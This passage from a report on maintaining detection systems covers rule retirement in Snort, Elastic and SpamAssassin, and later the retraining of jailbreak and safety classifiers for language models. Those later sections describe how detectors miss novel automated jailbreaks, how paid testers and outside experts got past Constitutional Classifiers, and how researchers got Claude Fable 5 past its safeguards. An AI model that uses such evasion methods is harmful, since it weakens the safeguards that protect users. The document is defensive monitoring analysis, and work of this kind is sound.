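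*Snort VRT Default Ruleset Rebalancing* (Esler, 2013) announced a review in the third quarter of every year, which sets the timetable for removals. A rule for a 2024 vulnerability with a score of 10, outside the exempt categories, would at first qualify for all three policies. It would leave Connectivity and Balanced in the third quarter of 2027 and Security a year later. If the score were 9.1, the rule would never enter Connectivity but would leave the other two policies on the same dates. If it were 8.2, the rule would appear only in Security, until the third quarter of 2028. If the vulnerability with a score of 9.1 allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query, its rule could stay in Balanced and Security indefinitely.

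These are the earliest dates on which the rules would leave the policy. Cisco says Talos may skip major removals if it is satisfied with the number of rules and the policy's performance. Mullen (2018) explains in *Snort VRT Default Ruleset Rebalancing* that the maintainers add rules that miss the cut-offs if they consider them important enough, but generally don't remove rules that meet them. This protects some old rules that still matter, but it also lets a rule with many false alarms stay in a policy because the vulnerability it covers is recent and severe.

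Cisco measures a rule's age from the year of the vulnerability, which can differ from the year attacks begin. If attackers began exploiting a 2021 vulnerability in 2026, a new rule for it would already be too old for all three policies, and the maintainers would have to make an exception. The exemptions reduce this problem for four kinds of threat. Cisco doesn't state whether rules in those categories also need a minimum CVSS score. The category alone is probably enough, because Cisco's example of a rule enabled in Balanced and Security detects malware contacting its controller, which isn't a vulnerability and so wouldn't normally have a score.

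Cisco's statement of the criteria uses 2019 as its example year, and no later cut-offs appear to have replaced the ones it gives. Those cut-offs are the same as in 2013, although in 2013 the Security policy had a fifth exempt category, application detection. Cisco's *Intrusion rule updates* still describes policies that enable different rules, so the system remains in use even if the cut-offs have changed.

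A newer setting in Snort 3 lets customers choose the age limit. Cisco Talos describes groups of rules for low, medium, high and critical vulnerabilities, with coverage of the last 2, 5 or 10 years, all years or none. A hospital with old equipment it can't patch could choose 10 years, while a company that replaces its computers often might choose 2.

Removing a rule from a Snort policy also has milder consequences than retiring a ClamAV signature. Snort's rule update *Talos Rules 2025-11-06* (2025) changes two disabled-by-default rules for a Windows font vulnerability. Talos still ships and edits these rules, so an administrator can switch them on, whereas a ClamAV user cannot switch on a signature that is no longer in the database.

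### Elastic's recorded reasons

Elastic, which sells software for searching and monitoring logs, has a written procedure for retiring detection rules but no numerical cut-off. Under *Deprecating rules* (2026), a developer can simply delete a rule that has never reached customers. For a released rule, the developer must:

1. Change its maturity setting to "deprecated".
2. Move its file to a folder for deprecated rules.
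3. Add the deprecation date and update the file's modification date to match.
4. Add a short reason, such as the name of the replacement, in the same code change that marks the rule as deprecated.

When the team next locks the rule versions, it adds the rule to a separate list of deprecated rules. From version 9.4 of the software onwards, customers can read why the rule was deprecated.

The requirement to record a reason is new. In March 2026, people discussing a code change by dplumlee (2026), *Includes deprecated rule stubs to the package for upstream testing*, still treated the reason as optional, and one reviewer was unsure whether the customer interface would ever show it. By late April, the published procedure required it. In test packages for the code change, the entry for an older rule about creating Amazon Redshift databases had no reason, so customers may not learn why Elastic retired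 some earlier rules.

Retiring a rule is easy to justify when the event it detects can no longer happen. Songer (2021) wrote a rule with Elastic that flagged the creation of a security group, a set of network permissions, for databases on Amazon's cloud service. Only databases on an older Amazon network used that kind of group, and Amazon has fully retired that network. Elastic shipped the rule with "Deprecated" in its name for at least two release cycles, then completed the deprecation in January 2026. The rule is still useful for searching old logs, but the way the service works now prevents new matches, which was not true in ClamAV's case.

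Elastic's *Deprecated prebuilt detection rules* also includes rules that detected when someone created or stopped a cloud database, which people still do all the time. Elastic's developers retired these rules to reduce noise, and argued that other rules cover the more dangerous events, such as exporting a database or making it public. This is a weaker reason because it depends on the other rules staying in place. If Elastic later retires one of them, somebody has to remember that this retirement relied on it, which is more likely if the reason was recorded.

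Customers make the final decision about their installed copies. Elastic's *Manage detection rules* explains that a deprecated rule gets no more updates or fixes, and that a customer can delete it or first duplicate it as a custom rule, which the customer then has to maintain. Splunk, another security software company, retires detections on grounds similar to Elastic's. Its *Deprecated Detections* allows retirement when an attack is no longer relevant or when Splunk's researchers have built a better way to detect it.

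### SpamAssassin's nightly tests

SpamAssassin, an open-source spam filter, adds up the scores of all the rules that match a message. To test the rules, volunteers run them on their own hand-sorted mail and submit the results. Apache SpamAssassin's *Rescore Mass-Check* describes a collection of about a million messages from about 15 people. The project also runs tests every night, and its main measure is the S/O ratio:

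S/O = share of spam matched / (share of spam matched + share of legitimate mail matched)

According to Apache SpamAssassin's *Rules Project*, a spam rule needs an S/O ratio of at least 0.95 and must match more than 0.25% of spam to enter the core set. A rule with a ratio of 0.95 matches spam at 19 times the rate at which it matches legitimate mail. That is useful in an inbox where spam is common, especially as other rules also contribute to the score. But at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector with the same ratio would have a precision of only about 0.19%.

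The minimum share can also exclude rules for rare spam. A rule that caught every copy of a scam making up 0.1% of spam would fall below the documented 0.25% minimum, even with no false alarms. The project's code used a lower minimum, at least in 2006. Mason (2006), in *RFE*, gives a default of 0.02%, which this rule would pass. The documentation states that it is partly out of date, so 0.25% may never have been the working limit.

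Apache SpamAssassin's *Rule Promotion and the sa-update Backend* says that a program decides each night which rules to promote to the active set, based on the previous day's accuracy figures. Deletion from the core set is slower, because the project's *Rule Life Cycle* says that someone has to delete a core rule by hand after it has scored badly for an extended period. A script helps find such rules by listing poor performers over the past three nights, with an S/O threshold of 0.8. It comes with a warning that rules requiring network lookups will appear to have no matches unless their settings identify them as network rules. An operator who deleted every rule with no matches could therefore remove working rules that the test had never properly run.

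Apache SpamAssassin's rule for messages that falsely claim to come from eBay shows how quickly performance can change. Comments in the rule file list its S/O ratio as 0.765 in December 2009, 0.092 in February 2010 and only 0.278 in May. Between December and February, the share of spam it matched fell from 0.0684% to 0.0017%, while the share of legitimate mail it matched barely changed, from 0.0210% to 0.0185%. In half a million spam messages, 0.0017% is about nine messages, so the exact February ratio is uncertain. The comments also note that the test ignored DKIM, a method of verifying senders, so some of the apparent false alarms may have come from the test.

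The S/O ratio doesn't show whether other rules would have caught the same spam. Apache SpamAssassin's *Bug 6010* proposed testing rules separately on spam that had received a low total score, perhaps under 10 points. In its example, one rule matches 0.79% of all spam but 10.6% of the low-scoring spam, where an extra match is most likely to make a difference. It proposed showing developers this figure without making it a condition for promotion. The match rate on low-scoring spam would have been a better guide to retirement than the overall match rate, because a rule can match a lot of spam that other rules already catch.

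### Choosing a set of fraud rules

In *ARMS*, Aparício, Barata and colleagues (2020) measure what each rule contributes to a whole system. They work at Feedzai, which detects payment fraud. In its systems, a trained model scores each transaction, and rules then use the score and other information to accept the transaction, decline it or send it to an analyst. If several rules match, the system applies the one with the highest priority.

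Testing each rule alone is therefore misleading. Suppose one rule accepts payments from trusted customers and another, with a lower priority, declines large payments. If the operator removes the first rule, the second will start declining large payments from trusted customers. Some rules also add users or cards to a blacklist, and others decline later transactions from users or cards on it. Removing a rule that adds entries can therefore stop another rule from matching transactions weeks later.

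ARMS recreates these interactions on past transactions. It first works out which blacklist entries depend on which rules, then measures the original system's performance as a baseline. It can also add copies of existing rules with different priorities. Finally, it searches for a set of active rules that minimises a loss chosen by the client, such as the number of rules, while keeping the original recall. A system of 51 rules has about 2.3 quadrillion possible subsets, which is too many to try, so ARMS uses random search, a greedy method that adds one rule at a time, or a genetic algorithm that repeatedly varies and combines promising sets.

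Aparício and colleagues tested ARMS on synthetic data and on two real clients' systems. ARMS maintained the original performance with about 50% of the rules in one client's system and about 20% in the other. They also describe earlier work by Gianini and colleagues, who used Shapley values to reduce 51 rules to 30 without lowering the F-score. A rule's Shapley value is its average contribution across the different combinations of rules it could join.

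Pruning the set as a whole accounts for overlap between rules, which testing each rule separately can miss. If two rules each catch 100 frauds and share 95 of them, removing either loses only 5, but removing both loses 105. The operator therefore has to measure the remaining rules again after every removal, as ARMS does each time it evaluates a new set.

The reductions don't show that the deleted rules were useless. If the data contained 10,000 frauds and one rule was the only one to catch 3 of them, deleting it would lower recall by 0.03 percentage points. A search that rewards smaller rule sets would probably delete it. The loss in the published algorithm depends on counts of correct and incorrect decisions, so a client would have to adapt it to give large frauds more weight than small ones. The selective labels problem applies here too, because the labels come from disputed payments and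 analysts' decisions, and nobody can dispute a payment that the system declined.

### Where the criteria disagree

Judging the same detectors by age, match count or measured contribution can lead to very different decisions. In this invented example, a fifth detector catches every real failure that A and D catch.

| Detector | Age of threat | Matches last year | Real failures among them | Failures only it caught |
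|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 years | 40,000 | 40,000 | 0 |
| B | 1 year | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 9 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 2 years | 5,000 | 50 | 0 |

An age limit of three years would keep B and D, and a minimum of ten matches would keep A and D. A requirement to catch at least one failure that no other detector caught would keep only C. D passes two of the three tests even though 99% of its matches are false alarms and another detector also catches the rest. C fails the age and match-count tests, which are easier to run, but it is the only one of the four whose removal would have let failures through last year.

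Age is the easiest criterion to apply because it requires no traffic data. It also lets customers predict when a rule will be retired, but attackers can do the same if the cut-offs are public. Match counts require data from live systems, and measured contribution also requires labels and a way to rerun the whole set. Contribution is the best guide for an established detector, but it can undervalue a new one like B, which may have had no chance to catch anything. SpamAssassin's script therefore does not require the three-night record for new rules, so that the project can respond quickly to a sudden outbreak.

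An operator can avoid the worst mistakes by labeling only the matches of detectors that have few. These are the detectors that a match count would remove, and they are also the quickest to check. At two minutes an item, reviewing both of C's matches would take four minutes, and rerunning the other detectors on those two items would show that only C caught them. A detector with no matches leaves nothing to review, so the operator has to ask whether the threat can still occur, as Elastic's developers could for Amazon's old security groups.

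## Retraining and replacing safety classifiers for language models

A safety classifier can learn from new attacks, so its operator usually replaces it with a retrained or redesigned version, whereas maintainers of malware signatures, which can't learn, mostly choose between keeping a signature and dropping it. To replace a classifier, the operator needs labels for the new attacks and a way to check whether the new version misses anything the old one caught.

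### Ten months of jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured how a jailbreak detector's performance changes over time. Their dataset contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. It includes only jailbreaks that fit in a single message and are universal, meaning the same text works with many harmful requests.

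The harmless prompts are real messages to a public chatbot, but most of the attacks are simulated. About 900 attacks came from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the researchers relabelled them by hand because the original labels were unreliable. The other 3,000 are copies of 76 texts from a website where users voted on jailbreaks. The researchers drew ten attacks for each day, some in proportion to total votes, to imitate novices, and others in proportion to how fast the votes were rising, to imitate people who follow the latest methods. They attached a different harmful request to each copy. Each text appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that has learned one gets many more chances to recognise it.

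The detector was a small language model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month's labelled prompts. Without further training, its recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 99.8% to 94.5% by the last month, so the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. That false positive rate corresponds to only about 20 false alarms among the harmless prompts over the whole period, or two in an average month, so a few unusual prompts could noticeably change the final figure.

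Piet and colleagues also retrained the detector every week in two ways. One version learned from the true label of every new prompt, as if people had read them all. The other used self-training, in which the current detector labels the week's prompts and the next detector trains on those labels. Over the whole period, both methods reached 99.7% recall at a 0.1% false positive rate, so human labels after the first month did not improve recall over self-training in this test. The detector that was never retrained reached 95.8% at the same false positive rate.

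That result depended on a good start and frequent updates. The table gives recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Labelled data at the start | Later training | No retraining | Human labels | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One month | Weekly, only the most uncertain half of the data | 98.0% | Not reported | 97.8% |
| One week | Weekly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
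| One week | Monthly | 98.0% | 99.8% | 96.7% |
| One week | Every two months | 98.0% | 99.7% | 96.3% |
| One month | Weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 93.5% | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| One month | Weekly, only the final layer of the 3-billion model | 96.4% | 99.9% | 95.6% |

In five of the seven rows, self-training did worse than leaving the detector unchanged. Most of these experiments ran only once, so the smallest differences may be noise. A plausible explanation for the worse results is that when the detector misses a new attack, it labels the attack as harmless, and its successor learns to treat similar prompts as harmless. Human labels would correct this error. Self-training works when each week's attacks are similar enough to the previous week's that the current detector labels nearly all of them correctly.

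The dataset also made self-training easier because about one prompt in six was an attack. With that mix, 99.7% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate mean that more than 99% of the prompts the detector labels as jailbreaks are jailbreaks. If only 1 in 10,000 prompts were an attack, the same detector would raise about ten false alarms for every attack it caught, so roughly 91% of its jailbreak labels would be wrong. An operator with traffic like that would need people to check at least the flagged prompts before training on them.

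Self-training is weakest against attacks unlike those seen before. When Piet and colleagues generated attacks with two automated methods that were absent from the dataset, the self-trained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the attacks that produced harmful answers. Retraining the detector on its own labels would have meant treating nearly nine in ten of these attacks as harmless. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. An attacker who keeps trying until an attack gets past the detector would supply the examples that self-training mislabels.

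The proposed remedy is a second detector, called active monitoring, that tests what a prompt does. If a prompt has produced a harmful answer, the system removes the harmful request from it, inserts ten known harmful requests in turn and checks whether a model answers them. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the system labels the prompt as a universal jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful attacks from the two automated methods. On the main dataset it caught 95.9% of successful jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, which is worse than the self-trained detector. It also can't block a request before the model answers, because it needs that answer. It is better suited to finding unfamiliar attacks for analysts to label, and those labels could be used in the next round of retraining.

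### AdaptiveGuard and what it forgets

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) updates a detector only when it receives an unfamiliar prompt. The detector is a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early language model. It represents each prompt as a list of numbers and measures how far that list is from the averages for safe and unsafe prompts in its training data. If the smaller of the two distances is greater than 99% of those in the training data, the system treats the prompt as unfamiliar and trains on it. Each update uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged.

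On ten kinds of jailbreak, the distance test identified 95.5% of the attacks as unfamiliar, with a precision of 96.8%. Yang and colleagues had already used 17,176 prompts from another jailbreak collection to help the model separate familiar from unfamiliar prompts, so the test attacks may not have been entirely new to the model. They then updated the detector on one kind of attack at a time. It reached its best recall on held-out attacks of the same kind after a median of two updates, although the slowest case took 38. The much larger Llama Guard needed a median of four.

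All the prompts in these updates were attacks. In live use, many unfamiliar prompts would be harmless, and someone would have to separate them from the attacks. The recall test also used only attacks, so a detector that had learned to flag every prompt would have scored 100%.

To measure forgetting, they retested the detector on 954 ordinary prompts after each round of updates. With LoRA, its F1 score barely changed, staying at about 85%. When they updated all the weights instead, F1 was 80%. If F1 refers to the unsafe class, a detector that flagged every prompt would also score about 80%, because 640 of the 954 prompts are unsafe. Updating all the weights may therefore have produced a detector that blocks almost every prompt, which would also explain its perfect recall on the new attacks. The false positive rate on the 314 safe prompts would show whether this happened, but they report only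 F1.

In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues updated one detector on all ten kinds of attack in sequence. Average recall was 98% when training on each attack stopped at 95% recall, and 100% when it continued through all the examples. They conclude that the detector retains what it learned about earlier attacks. But as they describe the procedure, they tested the detector on each attack just after updating it on that attack, so these figures wouldn't show whether it had forgotten the first attack by the tenth.

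### Testing a successor

An operator can check for this kind of forgetting with a frozen regression set, a fixed collection of labelled items that every new version classifies. The items must stay out of the training data, or the new version may memorise them. New attacks belong in a separate, dated part of the set, so that scores on the older part remain comparable between versions.

Total recall on the set isn't enough, because gains on some items can hide losses on others. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines a negative flip as an item that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate over N items is

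NFR = (number of items the old model got right and the new model gets wrong) / N

Suppose the regression set contains 1,000 real failures.

| | New detector catches it | New detector misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Old detector caught it** | 860 | 40 |
| **Old detector missed it** | 70 | 30 |

Recall on the 1,000 failures rises from 90% to 93%, but the new detector misses 40 that the old one caught, a negative flip rate of 4%. If those 40 include every stored example of one rare attack, the new detector no longer catches that attack. The operator should compute the negative flip rate on real failures separately from harmless items, because if only 1 in 1,000 items is a failure, these losses would add just 0.004 percentage points to the rate over all traffic.

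Negative flips can occur even when the training data stays the same. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new model with a different design can make fewer errors overall and still misclassify items that its predecessor got right. It also describes negative flips in robustness, where the new model classifies the original item correctly but misclassifies an altered version that the old model got right. A regression set for a safety classifier should therefore include disguised versions of harmful requests as well as plain ones.

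Adding the old training data to the new doesn't prevent negative flips either. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that the obvious procedure, fine-tuning the original pre-trained model again on all the data, produces many of them. It proposes interpolating between model weights to reduce the number while keeping the accuracy of the full update. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new classes, and they can affect items the old model classified with high confidence. An operator who adds a category of harm to a classifier should therefore retest all the existing categories, including their easy cases.

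Once the successor passes the regression set, the operator can test it on current traffic in a shadow run. Reviewers can concentrate on items that only one of the two detectors flags, since these include every real failure that the operator would start or stop catching by switching. This comparison doesn't reveal failures that both detectors miss. Also, if the old detector blocks requests before the model answers, a successor that reads answers has nothing to score for those requests.

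In a staged release, the new detector first acts on a small share of traffic, and the operator increases the share if nothing goes wrong. This reveals excess false alarms much sooner than lost recall. Suppose the new detector handles 1% of a million items a day, and 1 in 10,000 items is a real failure. Its 10,000 items would include about one real failure a day. If its false positive rate were 2% instead of the old detector's 1%, it would raise about 200 false alarms a day instead of 100, which the operator would notice at once. But its share would include only about 30 real failures a month, and misses raise no alert. Running the old detector silently on the same traffic would reveal some of those misses.

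A rollback returns the old detector to service. It requires the old weights, threshold and settings, and it works best if the operator has decided beforehand what would trigger it. The old detector must also work with the current model, and a probe built for an earlier model may not.

### From the first Constitutional Classifiers to the second

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented replacement of a deployed safety classifier. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written list of what the system should allow and forbid. The list mainly covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first generation reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Testers later got past the first generation by exploiting its use of separate classifiers for prompts and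 answers.

In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues described the successor, which they developed in three steps. They first replaced the prompt classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. This classifier did the work of both earlier ones but used 50% more compute. To reduce the compute, they put a smaller classifier in front of it, which passed on about 10% of traffic. The smaller classifier still read everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute, so they replaced it with a probe that used much less.

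The final system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the larger classifier's. Their errors are less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers. On about 7,000 stored jailbreak attempts, the combination let fewer attacks succeed than either part alone. However, for this comparison Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights that worked best on those same attempts, which biases the result in the combination's favor.

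Paid attackers then tried to get each system to answer eight questions about weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
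| First generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

Anthropic advertises a more than 40-fold saving in compute relative to the exchange classifier. The saving relative to the first-generation classifiers is about 29-fold. The classifiers now add about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

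The size of the reduction in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic says the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the first generation's 0.38%, a figure from an earlier paper. In the table, the first generation refused 0.073%, which makes the reduction about a third. The final system refused more traffic than either intermediate system. The 0.05% figure comes from a shadow run on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026.

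The evidence on robustness is encouraging but thinner. Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. None found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions in the required detail. But the low count could be due to chance. If the first and final systems were equally robust, and their 14 vulnerabilities fell at random across the attempts, there would be about a 15% chance of the final system having one or none. The protected models and the payment terms also changed between rounds. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and substantial effort.

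Cunningham and colleagues compare the systems' total rates but don't report negative flips, so it is unclear whether some attacks that the first generation blocked now get through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that Anthropic rolled out the new system in early 2026.

### Tightening and narrowing the classifiers on Claude Fable 5

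Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners, and relies on classifiers to keep dangerous abilities out of general use. When a classifier fires, the system sends the request to a less capable fallback model, so a false alarm usually gives the user a weaker answer instead of none.

Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers very broad at launch. According to IlSoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, it expected fewer than 5% of sessions to trigger a fallback, but an immunologist soon reported that standard cancer terminology was enough to trigger one. When Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" the day after the launch, the question also triggered a fallback, though it stopped doing so within days.

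The first major update made the classifiers stricter. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationalities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but Anthropic did not publish the size of the increase.

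The 99% figure is the classifier's recall on a single known technique that Anthropic had specifically trained it to detect. It shows that the repair worked but gives little information about other techniques. According to Anthropic, the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, and several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic therefore accepted more false alarms to block something it considered low-risk. That could still be reasonable, because the classifiers have a safety margin, which means they block some probably harmless requests in case some are harmful. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, but the announcement includes no results from those tests.

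On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost all biology questions at launch. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company consulted internal and external experts, rewrote the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly go through. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger a fallback, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons.

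Anthropic's only statement about missed harmful requests is that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. It doesn't report recall before or after the update, the number of test cases or the number of negative flips. The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure missed harmful requests either. If the old classifier caused 100,000 fallbacks, 20 of them for real attempts to develop a weapon, and the new one caused 15,000, the reduction would be 85% whether the new classifier still caught all 20 attempts or only 10.

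In both its June and August announcements, Anthropic quantified the improvement it wanted but not the likely downside. The June announcement gives a figure for attacks blocked but none for extra false alarms, and the August announcement gives a figure for fallbacks avoided but none for harmful requests missed. Anthropic has good reason to keep its test cases secret, since they could help attackers. But it could publish the classifier's recall on a private regression set, and the number of cases in that set, without showing anyone how to get past the classifier.

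Anthropic also introduced a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life-science professionals more permissive biology safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. This reduces false alarms for those users without narrowing the classifier for everyone else, but the program's safety depends on how well Anthropic checks who they are.

### Meta's replacement of human reviewers

Meta's recent change to content moderation mainly replaces people. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Meta replaced about half of its human moderation requests with language models in 2025 and planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's older filtering and classification algorithms still run alongside the language models, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى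 السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026).

Meta says that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers on average and find 10% more real violations. But employees told the Guardian in November 2026 that the systems often miss nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and remove posts that should stay up (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). They also said that Meta has cut its moderation teams so heavily that users now find it harder to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

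Both accounts could be true, because average accuracy can improve while accuracy in some languages gets worse. Suppose human reviewers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 on English posts and 200 on all others. If the new system makes 600 on English posts and 270 on the rest, the total falls by 13%, but mistakes outside English rise by 35%. Results for each language would show whether this happened. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) notes that Meta's figures come from internal tests and that the published accounts don't explain what counted as a mistake or which languages the tests covered. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

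Meta said on its Transparency Center site in March 2026 that it would move to AI-first enforcement only when the technology consistently outperformed its existing methods in all tests. If those tests include separate results for smaller languages, a 13% average gain alone wouldn't meet that condition.

Counts of wrongful removals are also weak evidence. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 657 incidents in the first half of 2026. Infobae reports that 514 of them occurred on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) instead attributes all 657 to Meta. Reports rose sharply on either count, but the group can record only the cases it learns about, some removals may have been correct, and the records don't show whether AI made the decision.

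The Decoder reports that Meta trains its language models on past decisions by human reviewers and has told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own Muse Spark. The error figures were published without naming the model they describe. Meta says that human experts will continue to train and evaluate the models and make the most complex decisions. Those experts will matter more as routine human review shrinks, because Meta will have fewer new human decisions to use for retraining the models or for noticing when they have begun to repeat their own mistakes.

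## Detectors tied to one version of a model

An update to the monitored model can make a detector stale even if users keep sending the same requests. A probe reads the model's activations, and some monitors read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Both kinds of input can change with every new version. A classifier that reads only prompts avoids this problem because the update doesn't change its input.

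### How a linear probe depends on the model's weights

A linear probe, the simplest kind, takes the activations at one layer as a list of numbers, z, often several thousand long. Training sets a weight for each of them, w, and a constant, b. The probe's score is

score = w·z + b

where w·z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. With logistic regression, the usual training method, a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of a failure, 2 to 88% and −2 to 12%.

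The activations depend on the model's weights in every layer up to the one the probe reads, so further training changes z. Developers train a new version to give better answers, and nothing in ordinary training is meant to keep z the same.

An update's effect on the probe depends on the direction in which it moves the activations. A probe that reads only two activations might have w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An attack at z = (2, 1) then scores 2. If an update moves it to (3, 3), it still scores 2. If an update moves it a shorter distance, to (1, 2), the score falls to −1 and the probe classifies the attack as harmless. If the new model has a different number of activations in that layer, the old probe can't run on it.

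### A simulated collapse

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such moves in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They ran 10,000 comments from Civil Comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen language models, a base model with 0.6 billion parameters and an instruction-tuned one with 4 billion. For each comment, they took the activations at the last token as an embedding of 896 or 1,024 numbers and rescaled it to length 1. A logistic regression trained on 7,000 of these embeddings had a ROC-AUC of 85% to 90% on the test comments.

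The researchers altered the test embeddings mathematically, without updating either model, and ran the unchanged classifier on the results. One alteration added random noise, another added the same vector to every embedding, and a third rotated the embeddings. A parameter, σ, set the size of each alteration.

When σ was below 0.01, ROC-AUC fell by less than 5%. Above 0.02, it fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of the errors had a confidence above 0.8. That share would be about 80% based on the other reported figures, which put confident errors at 38.4% of all test comments and accuracy at 51.7%.

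Confidence can stay high despite the failure because it depends on how far the score is from zero in either direction. Suppose a toxic comment scores 2, which gives 88% confidence that it is toxic. If drift lowers the score by 5, the classifier gives 95% confidence that the comment is harmless. Random drift moves many scores across zero without bringing them closer to it overall, so average confidence stays fairly high. A fall in average confidence from 0.85 to 0.73 could also come from a harmless change in what people write about, and an operator would need labelled items to identify the cause.

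Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning makes models harder to safeguard, because toxic and safe comments were about 20% less separable in the tuned model. But the tuned model was nearly seven times as large, so the comparison can't show which difference was responsible.

### How large the simulated drift was

According to Sahoo and colleagues, σ = 0.02 corresponds to about 1° of drift. If so, a barely noticeable update could destroy a classifier. But their formula for random noise adds it separately to each coordinate, with a standard deviation of σ. In 896 dimensions the total length of the noise is about

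σ × √d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

The embedding has a length of 1, and random noise in so many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to it, so the angle is about arctan(0.60), or 31°. An angle of 1° would require a σ of about 0.0006. At σ = 0.01, where the classifier still worked, the noise already moved the embeddings by about 17°.

The other two alterations do produce small angles at σ = 0.02, about 1.1° for adding a fixed vector and about 1.8° for the rotation. But adding the same vector to every embedding changes all the scores by almost the same amount, which should leave their ranking, and therefore ROC-AUC, nearly unchanged. Yet Sahoo and colleagues report that all three alterations, at their largest size, reduced ROC-AUC to roughly 46–52%. The published formula doesn't explain this, so the code needs checking before anyone relies on the result.

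Their signal-to-noise calculation doesn't explain a total collapse either. It assumes a typical score of 1 and, at σ = 0.02, noise with a standard deviation of about 0.6, which would change the sign of the score only about 5% of the time.

Random noise is also a poor substitute for a real update because it moves each embedding independently. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so similar prompts tend to move in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their simulation may not reflect real updates, and they list the size of drift in production as unknown.

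### Probes carried across real updates

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained a probe on each of four base models to separate safe prompts from unsafe ones, then ran it unchanged on two successors built from that base. One was the developer's instruction-tuned version, and the other was a distilled version that DeepSeek had trained on text written by its R1 reasoning model. The 450 prompts came from XSTest, where safe and unsafe prompts share alarming words. For example, "kill" is used in both a question about a computer process and one about a person.

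The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, yet ROC-AUC changed by only −1.1 to +2.7 points. A preliminary run tested something very close to the 1° claim, using models that had received only reinforcement learning after the base stage. Their activations had moved by about 1° or less on average, and ROC-AUC changed by at most 0.2 points. In the distilled models, activations moved by an average of 16° to 38°, a range that includes the 31° of the simulated noise, and the probes still worked. The angle alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a probe has stopped working.

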